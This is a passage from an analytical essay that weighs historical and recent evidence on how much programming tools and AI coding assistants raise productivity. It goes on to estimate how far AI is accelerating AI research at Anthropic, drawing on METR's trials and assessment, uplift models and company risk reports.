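Brooks's own forecast also holds up, because he ruled out a tenfold gain from a single development within ten years, whereas Luu adds up all the improvements over 34 years. Brooks wrote in 1995 that a tenfold gain over 40 years would be "hardly magical", and it works out at only 6 percent a year. Luu replies that nobody can say what counts as a single development, and that if two improvements together give a tenfold gain, people will use both. That is a reasonable point about how fast programming improves overall, but it is less helpful to a manager deciding what to expect from one new product.

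*Bullets of vaguely silvery hue* (2023), a web developer's defence of Brooks, describes diminishing returns in the developer's own field. Web programming made huge gains around 2000, when simpler languages and ready-made frameworks replaced heavier tools, but has made no comparable gains since. Automation might cut the time to set up a new web service from a week to an afternoon, but a team does that only once per service and still has to decide what the service should do. Even *Yes silver bullet* (2019), another critique of Brooks's essay, accepts that software has an inherent complexity that no invention is likely to remove.

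Luu is right that Brooks had no good grounds for his ceiling of two. Free libraries alone have probably beaten it for many programmers. Whatever one thinks of the examples, Luu has shown that the essential share of programming at one date is a poor guide to the total gain over several decades. The same point applies to alignment research. If experiments become a thousand times cheaper, researchers may run kinds of experiment that nobody now considers, and a study of how they currently spend their time could not measure the value of those experiments. But Luu hasn't shown that deciding what to build takes up a negligible part of programming.

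### The comparison with web search

Search engines and question sites such as Stack Overflow are the earlier tools most like a chatbot, since people use them for research as well as for code. Luu credits Stack Overflow with massively reducing accidental complexity, but gives no separate figure for the reduction.

One alignment researcher, writing about plans to build AI tools for the field, compared them to Google search. He argued that Google is useful but clearly didn't make research a hundred times as productive, since no such jump came soon after it appeared. He thought this was because the person using the tool still has to do the most important thinking. He found it plausible that tools of this kind could double productivity on the steps that hold up research into the hardest alignment problems, but thought a gain of five to ten times was optimistic.

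One reader tried to list products that had made research three times as fast and could not think of a convincing one. The reader guessed that Google Scholar, or all mathematical software combined, might have made research 1.3 to 2 times as productive, and suggested asking anyone who claims a tool tripled their productivity whether they would rather work nine hours a day without it or three hours with it.

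The argument is strong against a hundredfold gain, because nobody could have missed one, but much weaker against smaller gains. If search had made researchers 1.5 times as productive, the effect would be very hard to separate from changes in funding, the number of researchers and the difficulty of the remaining problems. Search also has the same limit as reuse. It can save a researcher weeks by finding an existing answer, but for an open problem it can only find related work.

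### A base rate for new tools

| Tool | Reported gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High-level languages | At least 5 times | General impression |
| Time-sharing | Debugging 50 to 300 percent faster | Experiment with 12 programmers |
| Structured programming | 3 times, over ten years | One analyst's estimate |
| Fourth-generation languages | From 90 percent slower to 4–5 times less effort | Three comparisons with COBOL |
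| CASE tools | Mostly around 10 percent, with one project at 128 percent | A few projects and a survey |
| Object-oriented programming without reuse | None detected | 19 IBM products |
| Code reuse | 1.5 to 3 times | Experiments with students |
| Web search for research | 1.3 to 2 times | Guesses |

This history alone suggests that a new programming tool will raise productivity by tens of percent in its first few years. A doubling would be a great success, and a promised tenfold gain would warrant suspicion. The larger figures in the table come mostly from impressions, small experiments or problems that suited the tool unusually well.

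Modest gains can still compound into the sort of change Luu describes. Ten improvements of 25 percent multiply to a factor of about nine, provided that each one speeds up the whole job by 25 percent and they don't all apply to the same part of it. Industry-wide figures don't establish whether this happened. QSM, a company that sells software for estimating projects, reported that average productivity in its database had generally risen since 1970, while Yourdon and Howard Rubin found a 13 percent decline over several years in the 1990s.

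This base rate applies to AI as long as people use it as they used the earlier tools, to carry out decisions they have already made. All of those tools left a person to decide what the program should do. The computer scientist David Parnas pointed out in 1985 that even users of "automatic programming" usually had to specify the method of solution, not just the problem. Carlini's agents worked out the method themselves when they built their C compiler.

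Some earlier tools did take over decisions. Compilers, for example, now choose which register holds each number, a choice programmers once made themselves. Programmers could safely delegate it because it is easy to test whether a program gives the right answers and runs fast enough. Once nobody spent time on this choice, people stopped thinking of it as part of the problem. Delegating it was part of what may have been the largest gain in the table, so the history gives some reason to expect a great deal from delegating decisions that have a clear test. None of these tools chose which question was worth asking or judged whether an unexpected result was believable, so they can't provide a base rate for tools that do.

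## How much AI assistants speed up programmers

Researchers have studied AI coding assistants far more closely than they studied compilers or CASE tools, using randomised trials and the work records of hundreds of thousands of people. The results still disagree, partly because the tools change faster than researchers can study them. Assistants went from suggesting the next few lines as a programmer typed in 2022 to working on a task unattended and submitting the code by 2026. Another reason is that researchers measure productivity in different ways. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 markers of productivity across the literature, of which a typical study uses five.

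### The first trials

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that completed code as people typed, took 56 percent less time than those without it. But the task was short and self-contained, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

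Later field experiments covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) puts the average gain at 26 percent, most of it among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 productivity studies published between 2022 and 2025. The effect size, which is the difference between the averages with and without AI divided by the spread of the results, was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two were not distinguishable from zero.

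Their pooled estimate also stayed flat as they added newer studies, which they took as a sign that better models may not be the main source of gains. The flat estimate is weak evidence for that, because a running average still includes studies of the oldest tools, and none of the studies is later than 2025.

### METR's 2025 trial

The most careful of the open-source studies came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers distrusted earlier field experiments that counted lines of code or pull requests. A pull request is a bundle of changes that a programmer submits for others to check and add to the shared code. Programmers can produce more pull requests just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

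Becker, Rush and colleagues measured time instead in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do their usual work on open-source projects. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the average project was ten years old and had more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All the developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. Because the developers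 defined the tasks before the coin flip, splitting up the work or writing longer code could not make AI look better.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had cut the time by 20 percent. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists forecasting 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

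The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. Their mistake was specifically in judging how AI affected their speed.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The AI struggled with large, complex codebases and lacked the unwritten knowledge that regular contributors had. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking or cleaning up its output. In the screen recordings, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more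 of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible.

The researchers found evidence against six other explanations, including cheating and the use of outdated models, but left ten open. One of the ten was inexperience with Cursor, which only 44 percent of the developers had used before, though those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount. These findings are all tentative because the subgroups were small.

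Developers may also have traded speed for ease. Some said working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel quicker. People sometimes underestimate the benefit, though. In the Copilot trial, participants estimated a gain of 35 percent, but the measured gain was 56 percent.

These explanations only partly support the sceptical argument. Knowing a project's unwritten rules is close to what Brooks meant by essential work, and AI was bad at it. But unreliability is a fault of particular models that better ones could fix. Even in early 2025, agents working alone could often get the core of a task right on some of these projects, while leaving out tests or documentation the project required.

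### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents were spreading among developers. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, supplying data on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) estimates that AI cut completion time by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with no effect.

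METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did, 30 to 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working slowly. Developers who switched to other work while an agent ran had trouble saying how long a task took.

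An invented example shows how much this kind of selection can hide. Suppose ten programmers join a trial, each with ten tasks that take an hour without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of each programmer's tasks and cuts the other two to six minutes each. Five of the programmers withhold both tasks that AI speeds up. Two other programmers, whose tasks would each take six minutes with AI, refuse to join.

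| Group of tasks | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks of all twelve programmers | 120 | 84 | 30% |
| All tasks of the ten who join | 100 | 82 | 18% |
| Tasks that the ten submit | 90 | 81 | 10% |

The trial would report a saving of 10 percent when the true saving was 30 percent. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that people submit. METR thinks the selection affected a minority of its developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI.

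In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's published data for signs of this and estimated a time saving of 6 percent across the whole sample. The saving was 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. The developer who gained most saved 25 percent. TFD then assumed that half the work was missing and that it resembled the most favourable work in the sample, which raised the overall estimate to 20 percent. The real figure could be higher. If people withheld tasks that AI shortened from 20 hours to two, adjusting the results for the submitted tasks would not recover that gain.

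The slowdown measured in 2025 no longer applies to current tools. In February 2026, METR thought developers were probably benefiting more from AI than a year earlier, and the models have improved considerably since then. The gap between how fast developers feel they work and how fast they actually work is still a problem, because much of the newer evidence comes from asking people how much faster they work.

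### Larger gains in 2026

Fewer programmers are willing to work without AI, so researchers now compare heavy use with light use, or one model with another. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks. They estimated that engineers completed 40.5 percent more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it, at the same measured level of effort. They compared each engineer's weeks with that same engineer's other weeks, so differences in skill between engineers can't explain the result. But engineers may use Copilot most in weeks when their tasks suit it.

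*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests merged (accepted into the shared code) per person. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

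AI may not account for all of that increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its original level as the developer used it more. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and better models may or may not have caused it. AI therefore multiplied the company's pull requests by between 1.5 and 2.09.

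There was little sign that people gamed the numerical target. Pull requests got larger, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12 percent in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects. The company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, so He and colleagues advise treating their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

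METR has also run a pilot in which everyone got the same task, so that nobody could withhold the tasks AI would speed up most. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This compares one AI model with another, so the total gain on this task was larger if Opus 4.6 already beat working by hand, but the task also had a single clear measure of success.

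### Time saved and value gained

People change what they do when some tasks start to take less time, so the value uplift can be much smaller than the time speedup. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. Each document or pull request initially takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

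The old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, a time speedup of 1.33. The new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI and now takes eight, a time speedup of 1.5. The value uplift lies between the two. If the value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, the uplift is 1.41. The three measures differ more when AI has a bigger effect, such as cutting the time for a pull request from five hours to one.

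| Measure | Pull request from 1 hour to 30 minutes | Pull request from 5 hours to 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time speedup on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value uplift | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Time speedup on new tasks | 1.5 | 3 |

This ordering assumes that people know which tasks AI speeds up and choose their work accordingly. METR's researchers use the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. For example, a researcher might have an AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project. Records of AI-assisted work contain many such tasks, so METR (2026), an analysis of coding agents' transcripts, treats the time savings it found as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

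Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers, asking separately how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Respondents estimated that this figure had been 1.3 times a year earlier and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

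There are good reasons to doubt the size of these figures. The year-earlier estimate refers to March 2025, when experienced developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI but believed they were faster, although the survey covered different people and kinds of work. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work from only two and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

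The gap between the speed and value figures is probably more reliable than either figure alone, because the same people gave both and general enthusiasm for AI should have raised both.

### From code to finished software

Finished software is a better guide to value than the amount of code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, matching each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work unattended, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. But they submitted only 2.5 times as many pull requests and published 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that people can use. More new apps appeared in three of the four marketplaces the paper examined, but total use of new apps did not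 rise in any of them.

These figures are a reason not to judge productivity by lines of code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but as Kwa (2026) points out, that does not mean they did eight times as much research.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. As an illustration, suppose code (X) and human effort (H) matter equally at one stage. With an elasticity of 0.25, the stage's output is

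Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. As X grows without limit, the first term disappears and Y approaches the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. Unlimited code would therefore raise output by only 26 percent unless people put in more effort. The Amdahl bound for a job that is half human work is higher, a doubling, because it assumes that people can put the time they save on coding into the rest of the job.

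*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern in records from 718 firms up to March 2026. Firms that adopted coding agents produced 30 percent more lines of code and 23 percent more pull requests. They did not complete significantly more tasks or projects, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision. AI assistants had so far increased the output of finished software by somewhere between zero and 30 percent, an ordinary gain for a new programming tool.

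The company with the doubling target ran into the same bottleneck. Its pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to check. The company kept up largely by handing reviews to AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent.

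Quality did not visibly suffer, since developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) similarly found that agent-written pull requests in popular projects needed no more follow-up work per line than human-written ones. But neither result rules out defects that take longer to appear, or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

Review, like debugging, mixes accidental and essential work, so a bottleneck in review doesn't necessarily come from essential complexity. AI reviewers may come to do the accidental part well. None of these studies measured how reviewers divide their time between the two, so we can't tell from them how much of the lost gain better tools could recover.

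## From faster programmers to faster research

Research at an AI company uses chips as well as people. Suppose a researcher has an idea for training models more efficiently, spends two working days coding it, and then trains some small models for three days to see whether it helps. If AI cuts the coding to two hours, that step becomes eight times as fast, but the whole test only shortens from five days to a little over three. The researcher can start on other ideas in the meantime, but those need chips too.

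AI companies have published figures for both researcher uplift and progress acceleration, which are easy to confuse. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective labour, as if the researcher worked that many times faster. Progress acceleration is how many times faster a whole laboratory or field advances. Progress also depends on compute and other inputs, so a company whose researchers work several times as fast may advance only somewhat faster.

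In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt proposes a definition of researcher uplift. A company's uplift is 4 if it would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up to have all its technical staff think, talk, write and code four times as fast.

Few published claims about productivity meet this standard. People might need four times as long to repeat last week's work without AI, but they may have done some of that work only because AI made it quick. Hiring four times as many people would be worth much less than a fourfold uplift, because they would have to coordinate. A company where AI does 90 percent of the work may have an uplift far below tenfold.

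### A model of labour and compute

The simplest way to relate uplift to acceleration is an equation that economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function. Let L be the amount of effective labour and C the amount of compute for experiments, both measured relative to some starting date. The rate of progress, relative to the same date, is

P = L^a × C^(1 − a)

The exponent *a* lies between 0 and 1 and represents how much progress depends on labour. Doubling both inputs doubles progress whatever the value of *a*. If only labour grows, C stays at 1, so P is L^a.

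When labour and compute matter equally, *a* is 0.5, and quadrupling labour doubles the speed of progress because the square root of 4 is 2. Research that needs little compute, such as studying transcripts of a model's conversations, might have an exponent of 0.8. Quadrupling labour would then make progress about three times as fast.

| Exponent on labour (a) | Progress with fourfold labour | Uplift needed to double progress | Uplift needed for tenfold progress |
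|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 10 | 2,150 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 18 |

Without more compute, the hundredfold increase in output that Leike has mentioned would require a 10,000-fold uplift if *a* is 0.5 and more than a 300-fold uplift if *a* is 0.8.

Unlike Amdahl's formula, this one has no ceiling. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. With an elasticity of 0.5 the equation becomes

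P = 1 / (a/L + (1 − a)/C)

which, if compute stays fixed, is Amdahl's formula with 1 − *a* as the share of the work that nobody speeds up. When *a* is 0.5, no amount of labour can then do more than double progress.

Current data can't show which version is right, because at an uplift of 1.5 the two equations give accelerations of 1.22 and 1.20, a difference too small to measure. At an uplift of 100 they give 10 and just under 2. Greenblatt thinks AI research is closer to the version without a ceiling, at least while labour and compute grow less than about thirtyfold, but is unsure about the exponents.

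In practice, compute also grows, by about threefold a year according to Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion. With an exponent of 0.45 on compute, this growth alone multiplies research effort by about 1.6 each year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research effort would be about five times as large. Some of the extra effort would only maintain the old pace, since improvements get harder to find.

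### Three estimates of the uplift a doubling requires

Anthropic treats an AI-driven doubling of its overall pace of progress as a warning threshold for automated research. In the system card for Mythos Preview, its most capable model in April 2026, the company reported a productivity uplift of about 4x. It estimated that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40x. Greenblatt guessed instead that the real uplift was about 1.55x and that a doubling would take far less than 40x.

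Greenblatt's calculation sets *a* at 0.55, so a fourfold uplift makes research on algorithms about 2.15 times as fast. But he attributes only two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms. The other third comes from training models with more compute, which faster researchers don't provide. Overall progress is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times the old rate. To double it, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 5.3. By the same formula, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast, but that is outside the range in which he trusts the formula.

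Kwa arrived at a lower requirement of 3.5 in July 2026. He used Greenblatt's exponents but stopped after the first step, asking what would double the pace of research rather than the pace at which models improve. Most of the difference between 3.5 and 5.3 therefore comes from the choice of what to double.

Kwa mainly wanted to infer the uplift from the eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's staff merge each day. Suppose that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. If code and other work combine according to a Cobb-Douglas production function, an eightfold increase in code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

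One objection is that extra code is worth little without extra thought. Kwa replies that researchers would then spend less of their time coding, so the eightfold increase in code would imply an even larger increase in coding speed. With an elasticity of 0.5 between code and other work, they would spend only 17 percent of their time coding and would have to produce code 23 times as fast. The time freed for other work would still give an uplift of 2.75. If code could easily replace other work, with an elasticity of 3, they would spend 95 percent of their time coding at only 4.2 times the old speed, for an uplift of 3.07.

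The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. Kwa found that developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this increase, and for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa also worried about code that people write because it has become easy or fun. His central estimate was 2.5.

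Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub developers gives a reason to lower the estimate. The developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, which would imply an uplift of more than 4 under Kwa's simplest formula, yet they published only 1.3 times as many releases. Releases are a poor measure of research, and Anthropic's staff may use AI better than these developers, but the comparison suggests that the formula can badly overestimate uplift when code becomes easy to produce.

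*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works in the opposite direction, from the speedup in progress to the uplift behind it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, started from her colleagues' finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. She reasoned that faster researchers improve only the algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by a factor of more than two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. She used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it. With *a* at 0.5, labour must have grown by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

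Cotra then accounted for diminishing returns. A laboratory that moves twice as fast also uses up the easier ideas twice as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of progress at the old pace doubles the labour needed for the next improvement. A laboratory at double speed gets through two such years in one, so it needs four times the labour to keep its pace, but hiring at the old rate supplies only twice as much. AI has to provide the rest, so uplift must keep growing just to keep the laboratory at double speed. Cotra estimated that after several months of faster progress the necessary uplift would be about 10, and called this very uncertain.

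| | Greenblatt | Kwa | Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What doubles | Overall AI progress | Research progress | Overall AI progress |
| Exponent on labour | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Separate allowance for training compute | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diminishing returns | No | No | Yes |
| Uplift needed | 5.3 | 3.5 | About 10 |

The exponent is the largest source of uncertainty, even though the three authors use nearly the same value. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. In his own calculation, an exponent of 0.3 gives a required uplift of 21 and an exponent of 0.7 gives 3.7, a wider spread than the one between the three estimates.

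### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on progress acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models.

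They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. To measure improvement, they used the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. They dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that models the company never released would count too. They then compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

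The score had grown 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress as it would have made in two at the old rate. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Different ways of treating task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

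When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 overstates the acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the 1.4 a less reliable guide to Anthropic. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the later change.

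In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic's earlier trend was about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, equivalent to about five months of extra progress, but the next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored within about a point of it. The released models alone are therefore consistent with a single jump at Mythos. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule this out, while METR more cautiously thought they made a lasting change more plausible.

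METR based its overall judgement on interviews and other internal measures as well as the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but they said neither 1.3 nor 3 times would surprise them.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but other explanations were harder to exclude. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. That kind of gain can be explained without AI doing research. But METR's baseline period already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival can't by itself explain a further speedup after October 2025.

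The evaluators thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. They guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, although Anthropic's own staff had no consensus. One researcher told them that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

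Combining METR's figures with Greenblatt's formula gives an estimate of the uplift. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI by itself has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which requires an uplift of nearly 4. The same calculation gives an uplift of about 1.75 if the true acceleration is 1.3, and more than 9 if it is 3. Allowing for diminishing returns, as Cotra does, would raise all three estimates. METR's assessment therefore supports a substantial uplift but leaves its size quite uncertain, and Cotra's tenfold figure is near the top of the supported range unless diminishing returns are strong.

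AI was still mainly helping people do the research. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding the acceleration back. This counts somewhat against the low-ceiling version of the labour-compute model. But at an uplift of 4, and with *a* at 0.5, that version still predicts a 1.6-fold acceleration, well inside METR's range.

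### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR disclosed that it had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are largely missing too.

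Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a reasonable commercial concern. METR was at least able to disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question.

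Bot Mutiny also lists METR's disclosures about its own position. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might cost it access to companies. Midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, had proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

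### Staff surveys and risk reports

Anthropic has more often relied on asking its employees. Its February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion about risk because of other evidence, but pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it.

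A larger poll followed in March. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that 130 people from its research teams compared their output with Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much output with the model. The question was better than most because it left out Cadillac tasks, but Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

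By October the estimates had tripled. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff on average put their speedup from the best internal model at about 12. Cotra notes that this closely matches her estimate of 10. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Greenblatt's formula is a reason for caution, since it implies that an uplift of 12 would make overall progress almost three times as fast, at the very top of the range METR considered unsurprising. Diminishing returns could reconcile the two figures, but so could people's tendency to overestimate their own speedup, which METR had found in its first trial of programmers.

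The company's official estimates have been lower. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, that version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

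METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The phrase "not yet by a factor of two" fits a speedup of 1.2 as well as one of 1.97, so most readers would not have guessed how close to two Anthropic thought it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

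Whether Anthropic has now crossed the threshold depends partly on the baseline. Cotra defines the threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. She thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR compared the past year with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had an especially fast stretch before AI helped much, the threshold would be higher than twice METR's baseline.

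The risk report also suggests that benchmark scores can miss gains in research ability. An internal model, Model 2, scored only 1.5 points higher on the AECI than Mythos 5, the company's leading model at the time. At the old rate, that is little more than a month of progress. But Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and left out many general skills. If so, a company could speed up its own research considerably before the change appeared in the index.

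### Google DeepMind's contrary report

Google DeepMind, by contrast, has reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

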